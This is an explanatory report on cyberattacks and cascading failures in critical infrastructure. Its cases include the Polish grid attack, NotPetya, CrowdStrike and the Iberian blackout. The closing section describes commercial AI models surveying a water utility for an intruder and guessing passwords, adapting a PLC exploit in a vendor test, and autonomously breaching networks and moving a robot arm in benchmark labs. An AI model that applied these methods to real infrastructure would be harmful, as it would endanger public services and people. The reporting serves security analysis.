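CERT Polska considers the manufacturer an opportunistic target with no link to the others. The attackers had programmed its firewall to send them an administrator's password every week, so changing the password would not have kept them out for long. They used a different wiper there, and CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of it, partly because it contained nonsensical comments. The wiper overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but this was slower than overwriting the whole file.

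Part of this was a reusable attack, as defined earlier. Entering through a Fortinet firewall and spreading a wiper from the domain controller worked in both an energy company and a factory. The attackers' method for disabling grid RTUs would have been useless in a factory without them. The steps an intruder takes in the business network carry over between industries more easily than the steps that target machinery.

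### The second heat plant

The attackers reached the smaller heat plant through a private mobile network, bypassing the business network. Wind farms often use such networks, which run on ordinary phone masts but are closed to the public internet, to communicate with the grid operator. The attackers went from a wind farm's firewall to its mobile router and from there into the mobile network, whose settings let any connected device contact any other. From 18 December they searched it repeatedly and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password and was also connected to the plant's control systems. The wind farm and the heat plant had no direct relationship apart from sharing this network.

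The grid operator had required the RTU to communicate with it over a simple serial link, which makes it harder to attack the operator from a farm. But it had set no rules for the router's administration page, which the attackers could reach through the firewall they already controlled.

On the morning of the 29th, the attackers stopped three Siemens PLCs, from the family that the NSA would warn about in August, and locked them with new passwords. The steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use shut down. At about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading the programs from backups. They restored the plant before customers lost heat or electricity.

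Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant's managers assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. Resetting the PLCs had shortened the outage but erased their logs, and the attackers had wrecked the controller they came in through. Reconstructing their route took more than three months, with help from a mobile router whose records happened to survive a reset. The August findings contradict the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026), which said in mid-January that there was no blackout "or other negative consequences".

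Such confusion is common among Dragos' clients. Dragos reports that 30% of its incident investigations in 2025 began with an operational problem that nobody could explain, and that 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for deciding when a malfunction should prompt a cyber investigation. Staff at the Polish plant had reason to suspect an attack because three controllers had passwords they had not set, though treating every odd reading as an attack would waste a great deal of time.

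CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by this route. It surveyed organisations with similar private networks and found that the same permissive settings are common in Poland, and it believes they are widespread abroad. It gives no counts. If it is right, many organisations share a weakness that internet scans like those Censys runs cannot detect, because the devices have no public address.

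Britain and the European Union attributed the December attack to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), according to SC Media UK's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB*. Koroleva (2026), in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*, dates the announcement to July 2026. CERT Polska's evidence on the servers and routers used in the attack also points to a group long associated with the FSB. Dragos instead names ELECTRUM, one of two groups it holds responsible for the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016. Western governments blame those power cuts on Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska found some resemblance between the wiper and tools linked to Sandworm, a group known for destructive attacks in Ukraine, but too little to establish whether Sandworm took part.

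### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline's system runs for more than 5,500 miles and carries nearly half the fuel that the US East Coast consumes. On 7 May 2021 the company discovered ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. A month later, chief executive Joseph Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the criminals had encrypted the company's IT systems and had probably entered through an old VPN profile that nobody was supposed to be using (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Blount said the password was complicated but the VPN did not require a second factor, according to Dark Reading's *Colonial Pipeline CEO*.

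The way in was therefore much like the one in Poland, but the effect on supply was the opposite. The Polish attackers destroyed control equipment at wind farms, and electricity kept flowing. At Colonial, criminals encrypted business computers, and the fuel stopped because the company shut down the pipeline. Senator Rob Portman said at the hearing that Colonial had disconnected its operational systems to keep the hackers from reaching them, which left the pipeline unusable. In his opening statement, Blount mentioned only isolating and containing the attack. Drivers panic-bought fuel, and many filling stations ran out. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of them.

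So how far intruders get does not reliably indicate how much the public loses. A wind farm can keep generating without its link to the grid operator, at least for a while. A pipeline company that does not know whether intruders have reached its controls has good reason to stop pumping, since a mistake could cause a spill or an explosion. If its managers can quickly confirm that the controls are clean, they may not have to stop. Separate networks and good records are therefore valuable even in an attack that never reaches a PLC.

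Cases like Colonial's are also hard to classify. Dragos argues that any incident that halts operations is an OT incident, even if it affected only ordinary Windows computers. Many engineering workstations and operator interfaces run Windows, and companies that dismiss an attack on them as an office problem will underestimate their risk. But the rule puts a wrecked RTU in the same category as an encrypted billing system, and the two need different defences. It also raises the number of incidents counted as OT, which is the market Dragos serves.

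### How common these conditions are

Dragos also publishes the best-known figures on the weaknesses behind these attacks. It sells monitoring for industrial networks, assesses plants and investigates incidents. The announcement of its 2026 report gives three findings:

- 81% of assessments identified poor segmentation between IT and OT.
- 73% of its incident cases involved compromised credentials for a VPN or jump host.
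- 46% of assessments found adequate monitoring of the OT network.

Dragos's 73% figure covers all the cases it has ever handled, not just those of 2025. The company's briefing for manufacturers also words it differently, as "active exploitation or credential reuse", which would include flawed devices as well as stolen passwords. This matters to owners because a second login factor helps mainly against stolen passwords.

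The announcement's claim that 46% of the assessed plants had adequate monitoring is even more doubtful. Dragos elsewhere reports substantial deficiencies in monitoring in 46% of its architecture reviews, and a chart in the briefing labels the same number "OT Visibility Gaps", so the announcement probably reversed the figure. On either reading, roughly half of the plants had poor monitoring. The meaning of the 56% from the penetration tests also varies between sources. *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026), a Dragos web page that introduces the report, gives it as the share that cannot see below the boundary between IT and OT.

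According to the same page, 30% of OT networks have visibility, while Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% worldwide have meaningful monitoring. In a survey that Christopher (2025) wrote up for the security-training organisation SANS, 12.6% of respondents reported full visibility of the stages of an industrial attack. These figures need not conflict, since "visibility" can mean anything from one sensor at the firewall to a record of every command. All three imply that most plants could not fully reconstruct an intrusion.

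Dragos does not say how many assessments or cases these percentages are based on. If the 73% came from 11 of 15 cases, chance alone could plausibly produce it with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 92%. If it came from 730 of 1,000 cases, the range would be about 70% to 76%.

Including more clients would not make them typical of industry. Companies call in incident investigators after something has gone wrong, and some order an assessment because they already suspect a problem, which would make the figures too high for industry as a whole. But a firm that can afford Dragos probably spends more on security than a small-town waterworks does, which would make the figures too low. Nobody can say which effect is larger without inspecting plants chosen at random.

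The 73% figure is also weaker evidence of the danger of remote access than it seems. If nearly every plant has a VPN, VPNs will feature in many incidents even if each one is fairly safe. To measure the added risk, researchers would need to know how many plants with the same kind of VPN had no incident, but Dragos' case files cover only plants that had one.

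## How can one failure stop several industries at once?

Attackers had to get past 30 firewalls to cut 30 Polish wind farms off from the grid operator. But a single failure can affect far more sites if they share a component or supplier (a common-mode failure) or depend on an organisation that stops working (a cascade). Simple arithmetic shows why people tend to underestimate common-mode failures.

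### Ten plants and one shared fault

Suppose ten plants in different industries each have a 2% chance of a serious computer failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k plants fail in a year is C(10,k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(10−k), where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k plants from ten. Adding this up for k = 5 to 10 gives the chance that at least five plants fail in the same year, which is about 0.00000074, or once in 1.35 million years. Even then, the failures would probably happen in different months.

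Now suppose that a tenth of each plant's risk comes from something all ten share, such as one supplier's software updates. Each plant has a 1.8% chance of failing on its own and a 0.2% chance of failing because of the shared fault, so its total risk is still about 2%. But about once in 500 years, the shared fault stops all ten plants on the same day, which makes losing at least half of them roughly 2,700 times more likely.

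No single plant looks any riskier than before. The share of years in which none of the ten plants fails even rises slightly, from 81.7% to 83.2%, because some failures now happen at the same time. A regulator who read 20 years of reports from all ten plants would have a 96% chance of finding no trace of the shared fault.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction of the risk (0.1 in this example). Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 American reactor safety study. The nuclear industry had good reason to take the lead because it relies heavily on redundancy, and a plant with three identical cooling pumps can still lose all three to a defect they share.

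Nobody knows beta for the software that waterworks and factories share, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value. If beta were only 1%, all ten plants would still fail together about once in 5,000 years. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that the model assumes the shared cause disables every unit. This assumption also makes the model too pessimistic, because in practice some computers will be switched off or running an older version.

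Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, define a common-cause failure in control software as one that needs both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. For example, a dormant bug in ten plants is a shared cause, and an automatic update that triggers it in all of them on the same morning is a coupling mechanism. Owners can seldom remove every bug, but they can weaken the coupling by installing the update at one plant first. The shared component can also be something other than industrial equipment, such as a cloud service, an AI model or, as in a 2017 case, a program for filing tax returns.

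### NotPetya, June 2017

On 27 June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm. Companies that did business in Ukraine used the firm's tax program, so hackers who had broken into the firm could reach all of them. Once inside a company, NotPetya spread through its network, often from a Ukrainian subsidiary to offices and factories abroad. On the first day, Fortune (2017) listed Ukrainian banks, the state power distributor and Kyiv's Boryspil airport among the victims. SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Attack Costs Big Companies Millions* reports damage to tens of thousands of systems in more than 65 countries.

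The table shows how four large companies fared. The costs and recovery times come from two CSHub articles, *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* and *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M*, and from IBTimes UK's *Wannacry and Petya*. Most of the effects come from a later Fortune article (2017).

| Company | Industry | Effect | Reported cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | Production of some drugs stopped | $310m in the first few months | Further losses expected in the fourth quarter |
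| Maersk | Shipping | Disruption at ports | $200–300m | Backlogs until the end of July |
| FedEx (TNT Express) | Deliveries | Staff returned to manual methods | $300m | Some systems affected until September |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | Production lines stopped | £90m in lost sales | Below full capacity until July |

These companies each had a branch in Ukraine and an office network that let a program spread from there to the rest of the company. They had different controllers and processes, and inspecting their PLCs would not have revealed what connected them.

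Estimates of the total damage vary by a factor of eight. The security company Cybereason added up the losses companies had reported and got $1.2 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which expected the real cost to be much higher. The White House later estimated $10 billion. Many victims, especially in Ukraine, never published their losses, so the higher figure is more plausible but harder to check.

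Merck borrowed HPV vaccine from the US government's emergency reserve while its own production was down, which partly protected its customers. Maersk's customers had no comparable reserve of shipping capacity, and the queue from a week-long port closure takes much longer than a week to clear.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The largest common-mode failure of recent years was caused by a faulty software update rather than an attack. On 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike distributed the update to its security software, which runs deep inside Windows to detect malicious programs. The update crashed 8.5 million devices, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024).

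The CrowdStrike update disrupted less than 1% of all Windows devices. But large organisations buy most of this kind of software, and they install it on their most critical computers. More than half of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) used CrowdStrike, and the update disrupted about a quarter of them, according to Quartz. Market share can therefore be a poor guide to common-mode risk. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts CrowdStrike's market share at only 15%, but reports that the outage affected every airline in the Fortune 500 and about three quarters of the leading banks and healthcare organisations.

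The $5.4 billion is an estimate by Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud outages and insures against them, and it excludes Microsoft. Healthcare lost the most in total ($1.9 billion), followed by banking ($1.15 billion), while airlines lost $860 million. The average loss per affected company ranged from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. Manufacturers may have lost less because PLCs do not run Windows, so a production line can continue for a while after the office computers crash. A factory whose operator interfaces ran the software would have been disrupted more. The head of Parametrix put worldwide losses at up to $15 billion, according to Neowin.

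The damage took 78 minutes, according to Neowin, but repairs took days. TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions* explains that many computers could not start properly, so they could not receive a corrected update over the network and staff had to repair them in person. By 24 July more than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were working again, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*. Five days is quick for so many machines, but most were in staffed buildings. If the same thing happened to computers in unstaffed substations and pump houses, technicians would have to drive to each one.

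The affected companies had all paid for better security. Fast, automatic updates are valuable in a security product because a new attack may arrive within hours, but they also spread a mistake to every machine before anyone can notice it on a few.

### Collins Aerospace, September 2025

Airlines at many airports share check-in desks and self-service kiosks, which is cheaper than each having its own. The American company Collins Aerospace supplies software called MUSE that lets them share this equipment, as Computer Weekly explains. On 19 September 2025 Collins discovered ransomware in MUSE, and electronic check-in and baggage systems failed at Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and Dublin.

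Collins' parent company, RTX, said in a filing with US regulators that MUSE runs on a customer-specific network outside RTX's corporate network, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This separation may have protected the rest of RTX, but several airports still lost the service at the same time.

Airports returned to checking in passengers by hand, which RTX described as a way to mitigate the problem in a statement reproduced in BeyondMachines' *Major cyberattack on Collins Aerospace disrupts European airport operations* (2025). This partly worked, as airlines cancelled dozens of flights rather than thousands. The Gazette reported that delays in London and Berlin had eased by Monday the 22nd, while Brussels still had serious disruption. But Berlin was still struggling, or struggling again, on Wednesday, while Collins continued to restore the software, according to Insurance Journal's *Collins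 Aerospace Working on Restoring Software for Airlines Hit by Cyberattack* (2025).

The outage affected multiple companies and countries, but all its direct victims were in aviation because only airports and airlines need MUSE. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update, by contrast, hit several industries. General-purpose software, such as an operating system or a security product, is used much more widely.

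### Four kinds of dependency

Cascades follow the ways in which infrastructures rely on one another. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, distinguish four kinds of dependency:

- *Physical*: one infrastructure needs what another produces. A pumping station needs electricity, and many power stations need cooling water.
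- *Cyber*: one infrastructure needs information that another carries. A grid operator needs a telecoms network to control a remote substation.
- *Geographic*: two infrastructures are close enough for one local event to damage both. A flood can destroy a power cable and a water main under the same bridge.
- *Logical*: two infrastructures are linked in some other way, often through markets, rules or human decisions. The panic-buying after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown is an example.

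Geographic dependency fits awkwardly in this list because the flood causes both failures, and neither failure leads to the other. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) observes that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber dependencies, and argues that logical ones deserve more attention. Logical dependencies are harder to find than a cable that an engineer can trace on a map, because they can depend on how people behave, such as what drivers do when they hear that fuel is running out.

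### The inoperability model

Economists have long used Wassily Leontief's input-output model to calculate how a change in one industry affects the others that trade with it. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted it to failures. They work with inoperability, which Santos (2006), in *Inoperability input‐output modeling of disruptions to interdependent economic systems*, expresses as the percentage of a system's intended production that a disruption affects. The equation is

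q = Aq + c

Here q lists the total inoperability of each infrastructure, and c lists the direct damage to each. A is a table with one coefficient for each pair of infrastructures, where a_ij is how much inoperability infrastructure i suffers per unit of inoperability in infrastructure j.

Suppose an attack directly removes 20% of a region's power supply. Water depends on power at 0.5, because most of its pumps are electric, and power depends on water at 0.1, because some power stations need it for cooling. Nothing damages the water system directly. The equation then becomes

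power loss = 0.20 + 0.1 × water loss
water loss = 0.5 × power loss

Substituting the water equation into the power equation gives power loss = 0.20 + 0.05 × power loss. The power loss is therefore 0.20 / 0.95, or about 21%, and the water loss is about 10.5%. Tracing the losses step by step gives the same result. Losing 20% of power reduces water by 10%, which reduces power by another 1%, which reduces water by another 0.5%. Each round trip adds a twentieth as much as the previous one, so the additional losses soon become negligible.

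With more infrastructures, the equation also captures indirect effects. Lecture slides from Politecnico di Milano (2025) contain a sample table for three infrastructures, here called X, Y and Z. Y does not depend on Z, but it depends on X at 0.4, and X depends on Z at 0.3. Z depends on X at 0.2 and on Y at 0.6. If Z suffers 10% direct damage, Y still loses 1.4% of its output. A company that checked only its direct suppliers would miss this risk.

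The model is useful for comparing dependencies, but it has serious limits as a forecast. It assumes that losses are proportional, so that losing 20% of the power always does twice as much harm as losing 10%. Real equipment often has thresholds instead. For example, a pumping station with a full tank and a generator works normally for several hours after losing grid power, then may stop completely. The equation can also give impossible results. If power and water each depended on the other at 0.9, the same attack would produce a power loss of 105%.

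The basic equation also leaves out time, so dynamic versions add a recovery rate for each infrastructure. In the Milan slides, an infrastructure has recovered when its loss falls to 1% of the initial value, which gives a rate of ln(100)/T for a recovery time T. A water system that needs five days to recover would still have 40% of its original loss after one day and 16% after two. This smooth curve fits a gradual repair better than it fits a generator running out of fuel. *Dynamic Inoperability Input Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (2025) lets the dependencies change as infrastructures move between states, and applies the method to linked power and water networks.

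Finding the coefficients is the hardest part. Leontief's tables record how much industries buy from each other, but spending is a poor measure of dependence. A water company may spend a small part of its budget on electricity and still need it to pump water. National tables also average over whole industries, so they cannot show which town will lose its water.

### Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers

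In late August 2025, a cyberattack forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to shut down its IT systems. Its factories stopped production for five weeks from 1 September, and thousands of firms that the attackers had not hacked lost business.

JLR's three British plants normally make about 1,000 vehicles a day. The company has nearly 1,000 direct suppliers and thousands more further down the chain, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’*. The suppliers' machines still worked, but their main customer had stopped taking parts, and some suppliers were also waiting for money they had already earned. On 23 September, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) extended the pause in production to 1 October. Two days later, JLR said it had restored much of its invoice-processing capacity and was working through a backlog of payments to suppliers.

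The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses the cost of cyber incidents, estimated that the JLR cyberattack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. It gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and warned that the cost could be higher if OT was significantly damaged, according to Wells (2025). Most of the loss came from the halt in production at JLR and its suppliers, but dealers, hauliers and local economies suffered too, according to Rediff's *JLR Cyberattack Triggers $2.55 Billion Shockwave* (2025).

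These figures come from a model, parts of which are open to question. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives JLR's own loss as £540 million, or £108 million for each week of the shutdown, but analysts cited by Pearson thought JLR was losing about £50 million a week. The insurance industry, which sells cover against such losses, funds the Centre. Even at half the estimate, the shutdown would still be one of Britain's most expensive cyber incidents.

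Will Mayes, the Centre's chief executive, told The Record that people usually expect systemic cyber risk to spread through shared IT, such as a cloud service or a common software platform. JLR's suppliers could have used completely different software and still lost the same orders. Using different software protects companies from common-mode failures, but it doesn't protect a supplier with only one big customer when that customer stops ordering.

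Stored water can keep a waterworks supplying customers through a power cut, but stored parts don't help a parts maker when nobody is buying. It needs cash to pay its staff until orders return, so the help after the JLR attack was financial. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR so that it could support its suppliers, and JLR offered to pay them early. Production began to resume in early October, but the Centre did not expect a full recovery until January 2026, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025).

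### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost practically all their electricity. More than 75 Spanish investigators inspected 14 companies on site and examined data from the control centres, but found no evidence that a cyber incident had caused the blackout, according to La Moncloa's *Consejo de Ministros* (2025), a transcript from the Spanish prime minister's office. They did find badly configured security measures that could expose the grid to future attacks.

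The failure began as a cascade within the power sector. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later in Badajoz, and 928 megawatts in several provinces a second after that. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high, but some of these had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating current that affects voltage without delivering useful energy. Each disconnection therefore pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect.

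The grid's automatic defences cut off some customers. This helps when there is too little generation, but it could not stop a surge in voltage. Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to switch it on manually and did not have time. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss in Granada, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. ENTSO-E found several interacting causes and no single root cause.

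The cause of the blackout made little difference at first to the industries that depend on electricity, because a train stops whether an attacker or a voltage surge has cut the power. The blackout is therefore good evidence of what a successful attack on a grid could do to other sectors. However, an attacker might also wreck the equipment that operators need to restore supply, as happened to remote-control equipment in Poland.

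#### Telecoms

Mobile phone masts switched to batteries and generators, and many failed as these ran out. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from phones to measure the effect in Portugal. The share of users without service, normally below 0.1%, rose above 10% within two hours and above a third by the evening. Since the country had lost virtually all its power, these shares are also rough estimates of the inoperability model's coefficient for how much telecoms depend on power. The coefficient was about 0.1 in the early afternoon and more than 0.33 in the evening, so a single value would not have been accurate for the whole day.

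The same blackout affected the four Portuguese operators very differently. At the worst point, about 16% of MEO's customers had no service, compared with nearly 30% at NOS, almost 70% at Vodafone and over 90% at DIGI. Kehoe attributes MEO's result to its large and widespread batteries. DIGI is harder to compare with the others because its network was new and concentrated in cities, where rooftop sites have little room for batteries. It was also down for more than a day, which suggests that central equipment failed as well as the masts. Still, the differences are so large that the operators' own preparations must have mattered a great deal.

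The internet's core held up better. *When the Lights Went Out*, by Oliver Hohlfeld and colleagues, examines four large internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. It reports that traffic fell by 33% to 70% within minutes but stayed at about its usual night-time level. The exchanges were still working, and most of the lost traffic was from homes and offices without power. Hours later, backup generators began to fail at one large data centre. Those failures disturbed internet routing around the world more than the blackout itself had.

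Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had power in all its substations by 4:00 the next morning, about 15 and a half hours after the blackout began, and had restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00. The industry standard for data centres requires enough backup fuel for 12 hours, according to Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*. A Spanish data centre with only the required fuel and no deliveries could therefore have lost power several hours before the grid returned.

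Shreedhar and colleagues also mapped which high-voltage substations probably supply 552 internet facilities across Europe, then simulated the loss of the 5% of substations most central to the grid. Losing them directly cut power to only 0.1% of the places where exchanges operate. Once the damage split the grid into isolated parts, the figure rose to between 9% and 52%, depending on whether those parts could keep running on their own. A company that checks only how well its nearest substation is protected will miss most of this risk.

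The Iberian power outage also disrupted services in countries that still had electricity. Morocco had internet outages partly because a major submarine cable operator relied on connections through Spain, according to Communications Daily's *Iberian Power Outage Shows How Interconnected Networks Are* (2025).

#### Transport, water and health

The power failure disrupted trains far more than flights. Rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers off more than 100 stranded trains, the prime minister said that night in La Moncloa's *Declaración del presidente del Gobierno tras la segunda reunión* (2025). In Madrid, 150,000 people were on the metro at the time, and 44 of its 230 trains stopped in tunnels, according to Comunidad de Madrid's *Díaz Ayuso agradece a los empleados de Metro su trabajo* (2025). Airlines cancelled only 344 of 6,000 flights in Spain, and the ports worked normally. Electric trains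 depend on power from the line, whereas aircraft carry their own fuel and airports have generators. Trains were still the main problem the next day, when mobile phones worked in 90% of the country and the airports were back to normal, according to La Moncloa (2025).

Many factories stopped and sent their workers home. Water utilities reported interruptions and low pressure, and how quickly they recovered depended on their backup power, according to Bluefield Research's *Spain’s Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025). Hospitals kept running on generators, though some regions had to ask for extra fuel.

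Backup power was also dangerous in some homes. At least seven people died as an indirect result of the blackout, and heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that carbon monoxide from emergency generators killed three of them.

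## How does AI change what it takes to attack or defend industrial systems?

OT's unfamiliarity has always given it some protection. A criminal who can break into almost any office network may not recognise a protection relay in a substation, and an expert on relays may not understand the control system in a brewery. Security experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) think that the expertise and effort OT demanded often discouraged hackers, and that AI is now removing much of that obstacle. If they are right, the change affects every sector at once, because the same language model can draw on manuals for relays, PLCs and building controls. An attacker would no longer need a different specialist for each industry.

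A lack of expertise does not always keep attackers out. In the water intrusions of July 2026, the intruders needed little more than an internet connection. AI should matter more when an intruder has to pick out industrial equipment among hundreds of office computers or adapt a tool to an unfamiliar controller. Another obstacle is knowing what a command will do to a particular process, which differs from industry to industry.

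### The Monterrey water utility

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the best-documented real case. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole government data and civilian records. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the intruder's files and asked Dragos to examine those about Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 items, most of them attack scripts written by AI.

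The intruder used two commercial AI products. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. In January 2026, after getting into the utility's business network, the intruder told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the plant and the office and has a web page for monitoring and controlling equipment. The intruder had not asked for industrial targets and showed no real knowledge of them, but Claude identified the server as a possible way into the plant and rated it a valuable target. It read the supplier's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the control system.

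So AI gave this intruder knowledge they lacked, but only enough to identify the server as a possible way into the industrial systems. Anyone with a little OT experience would probably have recognised the server too, so this kind of help benefits newcomers most. Dragos reports that Claude identified the server within hours of the break-in and that this usually takes a person "considerably longer", but it gives no figure for the comparison.

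The speed gain is easier to see in the office part of the intrusion. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques, and revised it whenever something failed. Another of its tools went from basic to professional in two days. In May, Dragos concluded that current models gave attackers no new OT-specific abilities, and said it had not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. By August, the NSA was warning of AI-written scripts made for Siemens controllers, so attackers had started to use AI on the industrial side as well.

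Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, also concludes that prevention alone is increasingly inadequate. That may be true, but prevention worked in Monterrey, where a single password was enough to protect the web page.

### One exploit, two controllers

An attack is easier to reuse when the attacker has to change less for each new target. In September 2026, Forescout tested whether AI could adapt an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, from one WAGO PLC to a similar model. The original exploit let Forescout's researchers run their own code on the PLC without a password. The flaw is in a networking component that other manufacturers' products also contain, so the test is relevant beyond WAGO.

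The researchers gave Claude the original exploit, a copy of the second controller's internal software and the controller itself. The first version of Claude could crash the controller but not run code on it. A more capable version eventually ran code on it, with a researcher pointing it to the right part of the software, supplying analysis when it asked and correcting false leads. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of working time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in usage fees. Claude then produced two working variants in 12 minutes.

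The researchers next asked for a version that would give them lasting remote control. One of Claude's attempts permanently destroyed the PLC.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI, and might not have broken the controller. The $536 also excludes the researcher's time and the earlier sessions. At the same rate, adapting the exploit to 100 controller models would cost about $54,000 in fees, which is little for a government. But it would also take about 850 hours, or five months of full-time work, from a specialist who would have to be present throughout, so specialists are still the scarce resource. Forescout sells security products and could have profited from a more frightening result, which makes its account more believable.

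This is less reassuring if the attacker wants sabotage rather than espionage, because destroying the controller may then be enough. Even the early attempts, which only crashed the device, could have stopped a pump until someone restarted it. The test also used versions of Claude that were no longer the strongest available. Repeating it with a current model would show whether the researcher is still necessary. Forescout expects the need for human help to fall.

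### Eighteen models on an office network

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American consulting firm and government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, compares many more models, but on office computers. Booz Allen gave 18 American and Chinese models control of an attacking computer and let them work without human help. One part of the test measured how well they could find flaws in software without seeing its source code. The other measured how far they got through a defended business network, from reconnaissance to full administrative control, both with and without a stolen login. Each model's index score is the average of its results on the two parts. Booz Allen checked every step against the network's own records, which guards against models reporting success when they have failed.

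| Model | Finding flaws | Breaking in | Index | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Moving between computers |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 38 | 38 | 38 | Moving between computers |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |
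| Qwen3-Coder (China) | 0 | 9 | 4 | None |

All but one of the 18 models got into the network, and four gained full control of it. Claude Mythos gained full control in every attempt that began with a stolen login, and it was the only model to do so without one. It was also the only one to exploit a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library. Many of the others did well on a flaw that the testers had planted in a small program, so tests with planted flaws probably exaggerate what most models can do in practice.

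The ranking may underestimate the weaker models. Booz Allen deliberately gave them no supporting software, but a real attacker can connect a model to memory, tools and feedback. With such software, Claude Sonnet performed about as well as Mythos, although Sonnet 5 had only reached initial access without it. Booz Allen expects most models to be capable of the full sequence within six months. Its later edition, which includes newer models, supersedes some of the original rankings.

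The test network resembled the business networks that intruders cross in much the same way in every industry, and it contained no pumps or breakers. Full control of an office network does not stop a turbine, so the index provides much more evidence about how intruders get in than about the physical damage they could then cause.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the threat. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 completed OT security assessments, and ExecutiveBiz reports that the firm launched a product against AI attackers together with the index. Booz Allen also called for enforceable deadlines by which infrastructure operators must show that they are ready for such attacks, which would presumably lead operators to hire firms like Booz Allen.

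### From the edge of the network to a robot arm

In October 2026 Booz Allen published a second test, with industrial equipment. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory. Its separate network zones held hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm. The testers told the models which network address ranges to examine but gave them no engineering documents or advice about OT. The models had to pause for human approval before anything moved.

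Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models achieved all eight goals. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In other runs, models replaced the picture on the control room's screens, identified a protective relay as critical to safety, and took control of a robot arm and moved it. One model found that a single server had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified. The model could have sent these devices commands while showing operators false readings.

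This is much stronger evidence for the experts' claim than Monterrey. The models received no OT guidance and still handled several kinds of equipment. They also recovered from mistakes. One altered the wrong copy of an operator interface, found that the screens had not changed, and looked for the right copy.

However, the models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, according to Pogorelec. Attackers already exploit these recurring weaknesses without AI. A skilled engineer could have made the same moves, but the AI saved time because one run combined work that used to take several specialists days. Having a human team attempt the same goals in the same laboratory, or repeating the test in a laboratory without default passwords, would show how large the saving is. The result of eight goals out of eight means only that some model reached each goal at least once,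 not that the models succeeded every time.

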